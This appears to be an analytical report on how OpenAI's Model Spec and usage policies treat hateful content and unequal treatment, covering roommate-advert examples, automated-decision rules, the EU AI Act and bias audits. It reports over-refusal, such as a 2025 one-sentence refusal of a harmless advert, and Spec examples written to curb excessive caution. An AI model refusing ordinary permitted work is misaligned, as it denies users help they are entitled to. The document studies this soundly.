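| Reasons to put Christians into camps | Refusal | No case for internment, but an offer to discuss religion in public life or the history of religious persecution |
| Roommate advert saying "No white people" | Refusal | The advert without the exclusion |

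The new answers are more useful to someone with an innocent purpose. A user who badly phrased a question about religious influence in politics now gets a way to continue. Someone with bad intentions may also learn more from the new answers. If a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the terrorist group ISIS, the model should refuse to write it, but may outline how such pamphlets create an "us vs. them" story and promise belonging. That outline could help a teacher recognise propaganda. It might also help a recruiter, though probably not much, since he would already know it.

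OpenAI also narrowed the educational exception. The model may now refer to or depict hateful content only if it meets the earlier conditions and does so "from an objective point of view". This makes the novelist's case harder, because a racist character does not speak objectively. A narrator might describe the speech from outside instead, but that would change the novel.

An example in the clause on violent extremism partly shows what OpenAI means by "objective". A user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, identifies it as extremist propaganda and explains that the language dehumanises people. The disapproved answer quotes the same words and says the slogan was common at the time. This is neutral and may well be true, but OpenAI faults the answer for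 lacking context and critical framing.

The rule for images is more lenient, since it also allows hateful symbols in neutral contexts. The rules may differ because a swastika on a model aeroplane is not a statement about anyone, whereas the slogan insults Jews wherever it appears.

Another new example is meant to prevent excessive caution. A user asks for a short paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy", the attempt to change gay or trans people's sexuality or gender, is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and a refusal violates the Spec. The approved answer cites the position of major medical bodies and includes a note that the criticism is of the practice, not any religion or group. Some supporters have religious reasons, so a cautious model might otherwise treat the criticism as an attack on their faith. OpenAI gives no example of a user who asks for a paragraph in favour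 of conversion therapy.

The hate clause also came to outrank OpenAI's system messages, which are instructions the company can insert into a conversation. In February, those messages had the same rank as the platform rules. In September, OpenAI renamed the top level Root and placed it above system messages. By October, the hate clause was at Root, while the clause on erotica and gore, previously at the same level, was one level lower. OpenAI can therefore use a system message to relax the limits on erotica for adult users, but it would have to change the Spec or the detailed policies behind it to relax the ban on hate.

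### One request in three versions

The roommate advert is the best case to follow, because OpenAI worded the request identically in both 2025 versions. The user asks for an advert for a flat in Brooklyn, describes the ideal roommate as fun and active, and adds "No white people".

It is unconfirmed which answer OpenAI recommended for this advert in May 2024. Discouraging hate was a default at the time, so the model should have objected to the exclusion unless instructed otherwise. A developer could in principle have given such an instruction, within the law and the usage policies.

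In February 2025 the recommended answer was a one-sentence refusal, which gave the user no help with the harmless parts of the advert and no explanation of what was wrong with it. In October 2025 the model was supposed to write a friendly advert for the flat, leave out the racial exclusion and explain that including it would be discriminatory. This tells the user which part was the problem, though they can still add the exclusion themselves in a few seconds, as they could after a refusal.

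In this example, the ban on hate evidently also covers some polite discrimination. By the definitions used so far, "No white people" counts as discrimination but not as hateful content, because it is not a slur and makes no claim about what white people are like. OpenAI's own explanation implies the same. The Model Spec has a separate clause, "Uphold fairness", on unequal treatment when the model helps with decisions, but OpenAI put the advert under the ban on hate.

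By contrast, the usage policies' ban on discrimination ended two days after the October version. If an employer asks for the job advert that excludes Romanians, the model should probably decline to write the exclusion, assuming "etc." covers nationality, even though the usage policies have no specific rule against it.

A user who failed to get the exclusion from ChatGPT might try the transformation exception by writing the whole advert himself and asking the model to improve the grammar. The exception seems to allow this if the exclusion counts only as hateful content. But it does not override the rule on applicable laws, which according to Mowshowitz's summary forbids the model to produce illegal content. So the answer would depend on whether the advert was legal where the user lived. If the advert said "No parents" instead, the user would not need the exception, because OpenAI wants the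 model to write that version as asked.

### The clause since October 2025

OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 versions do not list any change to the ban on hate. The notes do not list minor edits individually, so the clause's wording may have changed slightly.

The December version was mainly about teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. According to a partial copy of that version on the Chinese developer site CSDN, all the principles under the heading "Stay in bounds", which include the ban on hateful content, still apply to these users.

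The principles seem to restrict what teenagers can request under the abuse clause. The model should take extra care not to enable critiques of a young person's appearance, even if it might for an adult. For example, it can joke about a balding professor's hair at his request, but should probably decline when a 15-year-old asks for jokes about her weight.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Infobae's summary of the official changelog lists new guidance on context, human oversight and people's ability to make their own choices, but no change to the rules on hate. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The red lines, OpenAI's list of uses it will never allow, are also the same. In the October 2025 version they included genocide, persecution and "targeted or scaled exclusion", without naming any protected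 attributes.

The ban on hate therefore probably survives at the highest level. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved one principle, on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, from Root down to User. He also found that OpenAI's description of Root's purpose now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law. Hateful content fits the new description no better than the old one. OpenAI also removed passages about kindness and loving humanity, which Mowshowitz regretted. These passages concerned the model's character more than its treatment of hate, but little now seems to remain of the 2024 instruction to encourage kindness.

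His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of most of the 2025 examples on hate. Most readers would be sure whether a model should list reasons to intern Christians, for example. The 2025 examples don't cover the harder cases of the villain in a novel, the joke about one's own disability and the synthetic training data.

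### How closely the models follow the Spec

OpenAI warns in each version of the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tried to measure this gap for OpenAI. They divided the Spec into 225 "focus areas", each an important clause, and tested these with 596 short conversations. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. Each conversation had a short description of what would count as compliance.

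GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and the description. The researchers counted an answer as compliant if the median of five scores was 6 or 7. To check the descriptions, they also wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
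| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models follow the Spec more often than GPT-4o did. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that this is partly because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. GPT-5 Thinking may also have had an advantage because it was grading its own answers.

These percentages are a poor measure of hateful content. An answer could fail because it was too long or ignored a developer's instruction, so a score of 87 per cent does not mean that 13 per cent of answers were harmful. Guo and Wolfe report an improvement in avoiding prohibited content but give no separate figure for hateful content. Such a figure would probably be based on a handful of cases, since there were fewer than three conversations per focus area on average, and one failure could change it by many points. The conversations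 were also simple, everyday ones. They did not include disguised requests, such as asking for a racist pamphlet in the form of dialogue or satire.

*SpecEval* (2025), an independent audit with a similar method, broke AI developers' published specifications into separate statements, generated prompts to test each one and used AI models to judge the answers. It focused on whether a company's models satisfied the company's own specification when judged by that company's models. This is a modest standard, since a judge from the same company may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

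*SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found differences in compliance of up to 20 per cent between providers. That range again combines very different instructions. As the paper notes, OpenAI's Spec contains both explicit safety constraints, such as avoiding extremist content, and subjective traits, such as empathy. A model can express empathy poorly and still reliably refuse to insult anyone's religion. The audit dates from September 2025, so it could not test the "objective point of view" condition as it stood in the October text.

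## The rules against unequal treatment in decisions

A landlord's software can discriminate by ranking applicants with foreign-sounding surnames last, and a rule against hateful content doesn't cover that. Two OpenAI documents address such decisions. The usage policies limit which decisions customers may automate and how they may classify people, and under the Model Spec, the model should not favour anyone because of who they are.

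### From eligibility bans to human review

In the merged policy of February 2023, OpenAI prohibited "high risk government decision-making" and activity with a high risk of economic harm. The surviving copy gives no details of either category, but researchers who used the policy to grade models' answers reproduced more of it. According to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the government category covered law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum. *ASCENT* (2026) reproduces the economic category, which included gambling, payday lending and "automated determinations of eligibility for credit, employment, educational institutions, or public assistance services". The text in *ASCENT* is undated, but it still bans "military and warfare", words that OpenAI deleted in January 2024.

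The ban on eligibility decisions concerned how an organisation made them, so a bank that let GPT-4 reject loan applications broke the rule even if it treated everyone alike. The list did not include housing or insurance, so it did not cover the landlord's software. The ban on government decisions did not mention automation, which suggests that it applied even if an official made the final decision.

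The January 2024 version seems to have moved the limit into the list for developers and added housing and insurance, but its exact wording is unconfirmed. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". It named thirteen areas, including employment, housing, education, insurance, credit, migration and law enforcement. This added an exception for human review that the 2023 text did not have, so a police force could use the models for a decision about a suspect if a person reviewed it.

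In a statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in areas like national security without appropriate human review. This claim is broadly true for decisions about jobs and credit, but the earliest confirmed wording of this kind for national security is from October 2025.

The current clause, in force since 20 November 2026, refers to high-stakes "actions" instead of decisions. These include, according to OpenAI, any step that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or other important interests, such as making a payment or submitting a form. OpenAI described the change as a clarification, but it matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and may never announce a decision. An agent that withdraws a tenant's application has taken a high-stakes action, even if nobody asked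 it to decide who should get the flat. The clause also now introduces its list of areas with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. Law enforcement, like national security, now needs OpenAI's approval as well as human review.

The clause requires a review but does not describe what it must involve. Suppose a recruiter gives ChatGPT 400 applications, asks for the best 20 and reads only those. Nobody has reviewed the 380 rejections, so it is unclear whether she has complied with the clause.

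Even a thorough review would not guarantee equal treatment. If the recruiter read all 400 applications and agreed with a ranking that put most of the women near the bottom, she would meet the condition. The clause does not forbid unequal outcomes, require anyone to check for them or mention protected attributes. A reviewer who reads applications one at a time may also miss a small but consistent disadvantage.

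### Classifying people by their traits

OpenAI has separate rules on classifying people, which apply even with human review. In 2023 its privacy rules kept the 2022 ban on classifying people by protected characteristics. They also prohibited facial recognition of private individuals and the use of biometrics (body measurements, such as the shape of a face) to identify or assess people.

Since October 2025, OpenAI has prohibited evaluating or classifying people based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". The rule's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Social scoring means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them better or worse as a result. Two other clauses prohibit inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and using only personal traits or profiling to predict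 that someone will commit a crime.

The clause on classification is now the closest the usage policies come to banning discrimination. If the landlord tells the software to mark down applicants with foreign surnames, he is evaluating people by a personal trait and probably breaks the rule, even if he reads every application himself. The job advert that excludes Romanians is harder to fit under the clause, because writing an advert doesn't evaluate any particular person. The clause also doesn't clearly apply to a landlord who asks only for reliable tenants and unknowingly gets a biased ranking.

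Read literally, the clause also covers much ordinary work. For example, a manager who asks ChatGPT to compare two employees' diligence is evaluating them by a personal trait. OpenAI's examples suggest it meant more intrusive practices, but OpenAI does not define "personal traits".

### The comparison with Article 5

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits a short list of uses of AI. OpenAI summarises them for customers, and most have a counterpart in its usage policies:

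| Practice | Article 5 | Usage policies since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | Banned whatever the result |
| Inferring sensitive attributes | Banned if it uses biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with a limited exception | Banned for behaviour and personal traits as well as biometric data; no attributes named |
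| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same |
| Predicting crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits | Nearly the same |
| Facial recognition databases | Banned if built by untargeted scraping of images | Banned without the consent of the people concerned |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions | Banned for everyone, with no exception in the clause |

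OpenAI's rules are at least as broad as the Act's in nearly every row, and they apply worldwide. The difference is clearest for social scoring, which OpenAI's wording prohibits regardless of how the scores are used. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act prohibits only certain forms of social scoring, where the scores may lead to unjustified or disproportionate decisions.

The two texts on emotions look alike, but they may apply differently to a language model. According to *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, so it does not cover the analysis of written text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. Under the Commission's reading, an employer in Paris who pastes staff emails into ChatGPT and asks who is angry does not violate this part of Article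 5. The employer does seem to break OpenAI's policy, which makes no exception for text.

Muir and colleagues count the crime-prediction clause among the most stringent restrictions they found. They argue that it would prevent research on online warning signs of violence and terrorism. They may overstate its reach, because the clause bars only predictions based "solely" on personal traits or profiling. A study of explicit threats posted online could use the threats themselves as evidence. The clause on classifying people by their "social behavior" is probably a greater obstacle to such research.

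### How far the clauses have a legal origin

OpenAI updated its policies in January 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply. The timing alone is weak evidence of a link between the two, since OpenAI could have had other laws in mind.

The wording is better evidence. *ARES* (2026), a paper on testing AI models for weaknesses, reproduces an abridged usage policy without attributing it to OpenAI. The policy's second rule, on harming yourself or others, matches the known text of OpenAI's January 2024 policy. The first rule, "Comply with applicable laws", has eleven examples, and the last eight correspond one by one to the eight practices in Article 5. The one on exploiting vulnerabilities related to "age, disability, or socioeconomic circumstances" closely follows the Act's wording.

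This text seems very likely to be OpenAI's. If so, it dates from between January and October 2025, when the four rules were still in force, and shows that OpenAI copied the list from the Act almost whole and later moved most of it to the privacy section. The clauses on social scoring, emotions and crime prediction therefore almost certainly came from the Act. European law does not explain why OpenAI made some of these clauses broader than the Act or applied them outside Europe. In *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for customers, OpenAI asks them to avoid the prohibited practices only "where the EU AI Act applies".

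The high-stakes clause covers many of the areas that the Act classifies as high-risk, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The approach is also similar, since the Act permits AI in these areas but imposes duties such as human oversight. But OpenAI already restricted automated decisions in most of these areas in 2023, a year before the Act became law. OpenAI may have borrowed from the Commission's 2021 draft, which listed much the same areas, but the company has not confirmed this.

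### "Uphold fairness" in the Model Spec

In the "Uphold fairness" clause of its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to show a preference based on "demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it.

In OpenAI's example, two students, Mike and Maria, have written identical proofs. Their names suggest their gender and perhaps their family background, but neither affects whether a proof is valid, so the model should assess both proofs in the same way. The same presumably applies to its comments, so it should not call one proof rigorous and the other merely neat.

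The exception for law and context is necessary because equal treatment would sometimes be absurd. A shopping assistant has to refuse alcohol to a 15-year-old, and a medical assistant should take a patient's sex into account when it recommends screening. But "contextually" is a loose word. A restaurant owner might tell the model that her customers' preference for young waitresses counts as context. Her argument would fail under the law in many countries, but the model has to recognise this itself.

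Unlike the high-stakes clause, "Uphold fairness" concerns the result, so a teacher's review of the marks does not excuse the model for grading Maria more harshly. The rule is easier to apply to identical proofs than to real work. If Maria's proof were shorter and skipped a step, one pair of marks would not show whether the model was biased. If the teacher submits the proofs in separate conversations, the model cannot compare them.

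It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has changed the clause's wording since February 2025. OpenAI's red line against "targeted or scaled exclusion" would cover a bank that used ChatGPT to reject thousands of applicants from one ethnic group, but not an unfair mark for one student.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Researchers usually test for unequal treatment by changing only the name or another sign of identity in a request, as in the example of Mike and Maria.

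*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a large 2024 OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, tested whether ChatGPT answered users differently according to their names. The researchers used real requests, varied the stored user name, and had a language model look for differences that reflected harmful stereotypes. Less than 1 per cent of the differences linked to names reflected such stereotypes. Human raters agreed with the language model's judgments on gender more than 90 per cent of the time, but they agreed less often on race, so the results on race are less reliable.

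The study concerned people who use ChatGPT themselves. A low rate of stereotypes in their chats is weak evidence about the chances of a job applicant whose CV an employer submits to ChatGPT. The applicant never sees the answer and may lose a job because of it.

OpenAI's system cards have also reported results from a test called the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. Each question describes two people from different groups and asks, for instance, which of them was bad at maths. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say it can't tell. In the other version, the text does contain the answer, and the model should give it even if it fits a stereotype. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reported that GPT-5's reasoning model did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on the ambiguous questions and slightly worse on the others. BBQ measures whether a model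 jumps to conclusions, which is only part of making a fair hiring decision.

Independent audits come closer to real decisions. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models tended to score women higher and Black men lower. They estimated that this could change an applicant's probability of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. A recruiter reviewing a few dozen CVs would almost certainly not notice a gap that small, but it could affect many people if thousands of employers used the same model.

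Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added details to their prompts that an employer might include, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, and the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The two studies' results differ for Black men, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the prompt, so an employer can't assume that one audit's result applies to its own system.

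Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models they tested recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. With one OpenAI model, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate as white applicants. A plain instruction to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

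Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions did not work reliably once they added realistic details about the job. Weakening the model's internal representations of race and gender worked better, and usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1 per cent. That method requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI does not give API customers for its GPT models.

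## Which attributes were named, compared with civil-rights law and treaties

Few of OpenAI's rules on hate and unequal treatment name the groups they protect. Lists drawn up by lawmakers and social media companies help show what OpenAI left out and where its wording may have come from.

### The attributes by document

The table below compares OpenAI's texts with five outside lists. N means that a text names the attribute, O means that only an open phrase such as "identity" or "etc." could cover it, and a dash means neither. The marks are based only on the wording, so a court or reviewer might read a named attribute more broadly. "Sex" includes gender, and "nationality" includes national origin.

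One row comes from a research paper rather than a rule. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison, who were working at OpenAI, listed protected groups as part of an experiment on GPT-3.

The row for US civil-rights statutes combines the main federal laws on private employment and housing. The hate-crime law is the 2009 federal act on violent crimes motivated by bias. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) has two rows because its articles on equality and on hatred list different attributes. Meta's row follows its January 2025 hateful-conduct policy, and Meta may have changed the list since then.

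| Document | Race | Religion | Sex | Sexual orientation | Disability | Nationality | Caste | Age | Gender identity | Political opinion | Language | Property | Birth | Family status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALMS paper, 2021 | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| GPT-3 content filter | N | O | O | O | O | N | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
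| Bans on hate "based on identity", 2021 to January 2024 | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
| Moderation endpoint, since 2022 | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reviewer guidelines, 2023 | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
| Usage policies, January 2024 (discrimination) | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
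| Model Spec, October 2025 (hate) | N | N | N | N | N | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | – |
| Usage policies, since October 2025 (hate) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| US civil-rights statutes | N | N | N | – | N | N | – | N | – | – | – | – | – | N |
| US hate-crime law | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | – | N | – | – | – | – | – |
| ICCPR, Articles 2 and 26 | N | N | N | O | O | N | O | O | O | N | N | N | N | O |
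| ICCPR, Article 20 | N | N | – | – | – | N | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | N | – | – | – | – | – |

Apart from the research paper, only three of OpenAI's texts name any of these attributes: the documentation for the old content filter, the classifier's definitions and the 2025 Model Spec. Race is the only attribute that appears in all three. None of them names age, gender identity, political opinion, language, property, birth or family status.

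The O marks reflect a generous reading of the rules. Wealth is probably not part of anyone's "identity", and OpenAI never explained whether an insult to poor people would count as hate. Two passages in the first Model Spec addressed bias and slurs without naming any group. One told the model to "treat all demographics equally" and to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. The other, a rule that developers could not override, banned slurs as unsuitable for the workplace.

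Some of the dashes in the table understate what the law covers in practice. US employment law does not list sexual orientation or gender identity, but in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates on the basis of sex. OpenAI's labellers could likewise have taken "gender" in the classifier's definition to include transgender people. Meta counts age only when an attack combines it with another listed attribute, so the table leaves it out.

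### What the legal lists are for

Article 2 of the covenant requires states to secure its rights to everyone without distinction, and Article 26 guarantees equal protection of the law more generally. Both give the same examples of prohibited grounds, including language, political opinion, property and birth, and end with the open category "other status". A person whom the state treats worse because of a disability can therefore rely on them even though neither mentions disability.

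Article 20 requires states to ban some speech, but its list of attributes is closed and much shorter than the covenant's list for protection from unequal treatment. It covers only advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Hatred of women or of gay people is not on the list.

The United States has no general law against hate speech because the First Amendment protects most of it. The country also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a reservation to Article 20. Its civil-rights statutes apply to conduct such as hiring, firing and renting out housing. OpenAI therefore had no American legal definition of hate speech to copy when it wrote its own, though it could have taken a list of attributes from discrimination or hate-crime laws.

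These sources treat caste differently. No federal civil-rights statute names it, although some lawyers argue that race, religion or national origin already covers it. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, and California's governor vetoed a similar state bill that year. The UN convention against racial discrimination names "descent", and the committee that oversees the convention treats caste as part of descent.

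### The closest match

The classifier's definition most closely resembles Meta's list, which has a counterpart for each of the definition's eight attributes. Meta's list differs mainly in separating sex from gender identity and in adding serious disease. The eight attributes still appear in *Create moderation*, OpenAI's current reference page for developers.

The US hate-crime law also comes close to the classifier's list, but it does not name caste. The discrimination statutes are a poorer match because they name age and family status, which the list omits, and do not name sexual orientation, which it includes. The covenant's equality articles match even less well. They name language, political opinion, property and birth, which are not on the list, and leave out sexual orientation, disability and caste, which are.

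The resemblance to Meta's list does not prove that OpenAI copied it. OpenAI could have taken the word "caste" from Facebook's rules, which named it before the Moderation endpoint existed, but YouTube and Twitter also named it by 2022. According to The Future of Free Speech, the average number of protected categories on eight large platforms rose from fewer than five in 2011 to 12 by 2020. A team that wanted to detect hateful posts in 2022 would probably have written a similar list without modeling it on any one company's rules.

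The origin of the Model Spec's list is even harder to identify, because its five named attributes appear in the hate-crime law, in Meta's policy and in many others. UNESCO's definition of hate speech, which Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* quotes, matches the list less closely. It names religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and then adds any other "identity factor", so it covers gay and disabled people only through that general phrase.

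### The PALMS list and its sources

The PALMS paper is the closest to direct evidence that OpenAI's staff used legal sources. Solaiman and Dennison tested whether a small amount of extra training could make GPT-3 follow a chosen set of values. They picked sensitive topics, wrote down a position on each, and hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in line with those positions. Ten of the questions were about topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 were about broad subjects such as history and technology.

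They then trained GPT-3 on the answers and compared it with the original model and with a control version trained on extracts from books and Wikipedia. The version trained on the 80 answers received lower toxicity scores than either. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each text, also found that it matched the intended positions better. The effect was larger in larger models.

Solaiman and Dennison chose US and international human rights law as their standard, and explained in a footnote that this was the lens they "felt able to model". One of their positions was to oppose injustice and inequality, including harmful stereotypes about classes of people whom international law protects. An appendix lists 21 entries under protected groups "according to United States and United Nations guidelines", including all fourteen attributes in the table, along with colour, descent, genetic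 information, health, migration status, pregnancy and veteran status.

The paper cites two web pages for the list. One is a US Federal Trade Commission page on the No FEAR Act, which requires federal agencies to tell their staff about their rights against discrimination. The other is a UN human rights office page on equality. The entries "Property, birth, other status" and "Political/other opinion" closely follow the covenant's equality articles, and "Familial status" is a term from US housing law.

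The list also includes caste, which appeared in the classifier's definition 14 months later. No OpenAI text from before the list is known to mention it. Since no federal civil-rights statute mentions caste, Solaiman and Dennison most likely took it from UN sources. They thank Sandhini Agarwal and Lilian Weng, who later co-wrote the classifier paper with Markov, so at least two people who worked on the classifier probably knew of the list.

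OpenAI's definition of hate may have drawn on human rights law in this way, but no document confirms it. The classifier's list is far shorter, and OpenAI did not explain why it would have kept caste and dropped age. The two lists also had different purposes. Solaiman and Dennison used theirs to mark subjects that a model should handle with care, not to propose a ban on hateful content.

They wrote that their positions reflected a US perspective, influenced by American law and industry priorities, and that no checklist of harms could be exhaustive. They explicitly included majority groups, as OpenAI later did in its Model Spec examples about Christians and white people. This similarity is only weak evidence that the Model Spec borrowed from them, because US discrimination law also protects majorities.

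### The advert that says "No parents"

The October 2025 Model Spec has a second version of the Brooklyn roommate request, with "No parents" in place of "No white people". Here the model should keep the exclusion and put it in the headline, and a refusal would violate the Spec. OpenAI put this example under the rule on abuse, which users can override, rather than under the ban on hate. The example shows that "etc." does not cover parents, at least in an advert for a roommate, so the Spec's row has a dash under family status.

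The answer OpenAI recommends looks unlawful at first sight. Since 1988, the Fair Housing Act has protected familial status, which mainly means having children under 18 in the household. Its separate advertising rule bars anyone from making or publishing a notice about the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicates a preference or limitation based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin.

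The Act's ban on discriminatory adverts applies even to some owners who are exempt from most of its bans on refusing tenants. For example, an owner who lives in a building with no more than four flats may be free under this Act to turn a family away, and still break the law by saying so in an advert.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to the choice of a roommate. Fair housing groups had sued Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and matched people partly on the answers. The court interpreted "dwelling" as a self-contained home, not a room within one. It reasoned that a broader interpretation would let the government decide whom people live with in their own homes, raising serious doubts about whether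 the Act violated the constitutional right to choose one's close relationships.

On that reasoning, someone looking for a roommate may write "No parents" without breaking the Act. The advert is probably lawful under federal law, but the question is not settled for Brooklyn, because the ruling does not bind courts in New York and the state and city have their own anti-discrimination laws.

The ruling doesn't explain why OpenAI treats the two adverts differently. If the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover roommates, it prohibits neither exclusion, although other civil-rights laws might prohibit the racial one. If it does cover them, both exclusions are on its list. A model that followed the Act would therefore remove both phrases or neither. OpenAI's distinction makes more sense as one between groups that hate-speech rules usually protect and groups they usually don't. Meta's list, for example,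 includes race but not parenthood.

There is also a practical reason to treat parents differently. A tenant who works nights may not want a toddler in the next room, and the advert isn't contemptuous of anyone. There is no comparable reason to exclude white people from a shared flat.

The example could still mislead a model. Suppose a landlord asks for an advert for a whole flat and adds "No children". The flat is a dwelling on any interpretation, so the advertising rule applies unless the building qualifies as housing for older people. The Spec's rule on applicable laws should then stop the model from writing the exclusion. But the two requests look similar, and OpenAI gives no example that distinguishes a shared home from a separate one.

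### Did any company define who is protected?

When The Future of Free Speech objected in 2024 that no company precisely defined whom its hate rules protected, it relied on four questions from a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression:

- Which people or groups does the rule protect?
- What harm is the company trying to prevent?
- What kinds of hateful content does it restrict?
- Are any users exempt, such as journalists who report on hate speech?

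OpenAI got a "no" on all four, as did the other companies. Yet it had already published a precise answer to the question about protected groups. Its documentation page *Moderation*, in a copy printed on 1 March 2023, lists all eight of the classifier's attributes. The researchers collected the companies' policies ten months later.

They also ran their 28 prompts on controversial subjects through the Moderation endpoint's classifier, which flagged one. ChatGPT refused eight of them. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the model's refusals did not simply follow the classifier's definition of hate.

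The finding is correct for the terms of service and usage policies the researchers reviewed, but not for everything OpenAI had published. Since the endpoint was meant for checking compliance with the usage policies, a developer could reasonably have read its eight attributes as OpenAI's interpretation of "identity", although the policy itself did not adopt them. A user whose account OpenAI closed over an insult to pensioners could have objected that the list omitted age, and OpenAI could have replied that the policy was broader than the classifier.

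A precise list alone would not have satisfied the researchers, who also compared the policies with Article 20 and the convention against racial discrimination. Together, these cover nationality, race, ethnicity and religion. The special rapporteur had suggested that companies explain any departure from international standards, but OpenAI did not explain why it included gender, sexual orientation and disability, which fall outside those four grounds. By this standard, the classifier's definition is too broad, even though it is clear about whom it protects.

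The organisation's next assessment was similar. For its October 2025 report, The Future of Free Speech (2025) examined eight companies' terms and policies as of May and June that year, and found their restrictions on hate speech "generally vague". OpenAI scored 4 out of 16 for its terms and policies, while xAI scored highest with 11. OpenAI's model scored 12.8 out of 16 for its willingness to answer controversial prompts, and the company came second overall. The researchers collected the documents before OpenAI removed its ban on promoting hatred from the usage policies. They might welcome the removal as less restrictive, but it did not clarify whom OpenAI protects.

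### Closed lists and open lists

Closed lists are easier to obey and enforce. The UN Human Rights Committee says a restriction on expression should be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, a standard The Future of Free Speech applied to companies. The classifier's list meets that standard, and campaigners can see that it omits age and argue against the omission.

Precise rules may also protect a company from political pressure. The Future of Free Speech warned that vague policies make it easier for officials to pressure companies informally, because the companies can't point to a clear rule on what they allow. If a government asked OpenAI to treat criticism of a ruling party as hate, a rule covering "identity" would be easier to interpret that way than one naming eight attributes.

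The main argument for an open list is that a closed one leaves out groups its writers did not think of. Caste is an example. American law gives little reason to include it, so a company that relied on US statutes could easily have left out a form of abuse that affects millions of people. Adding more attributes doesn't fully solve this. Even the PALMS list, which has 21 entries, includes one that ends with "other status".

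A company can use open-ended phrases to avoid deciding which attributes its rules cover. Readers can't tell from "etc." whether the Model Spec protects people from insults about their language or politics. The "No parents" example settled one such question, but readers could not have predicted the answer from the list alone.

Following the covenant, OpenAI could keep lists of attributes open in rules about equal treatment and closed in rules that restrict speech. By that standard, the general reference to protected traits in its fairness clause is appropriate, but its ban on hateful content should name every attribute it covers. However, the covenant's closed list concerns speech that states must prohibit by law, while a user whom ChatGPT refuses loses only an answer. An open list is therefore easier to defend for refusals, particularly if OpenAI adds examples for the doubtful attributes.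 A closed list matters more where a user can lose an account, but the usage policies, which govern that penalty, now have no list of attributes.

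## What drove the changes

OpenAI has seldom explained the wording of particular rules on hate, but it has given general reasons for its revisions. In March 2026 it wrote that most Model Spec updates came from public feedback, problems that staff noticed during development, changes in its safety policies, and new capabilities or products. That list does not include law or politics, but employees from the legal, communications and global affairs teams also comment on drafts, so such concerns could affect the text without OpenAI announcing it.

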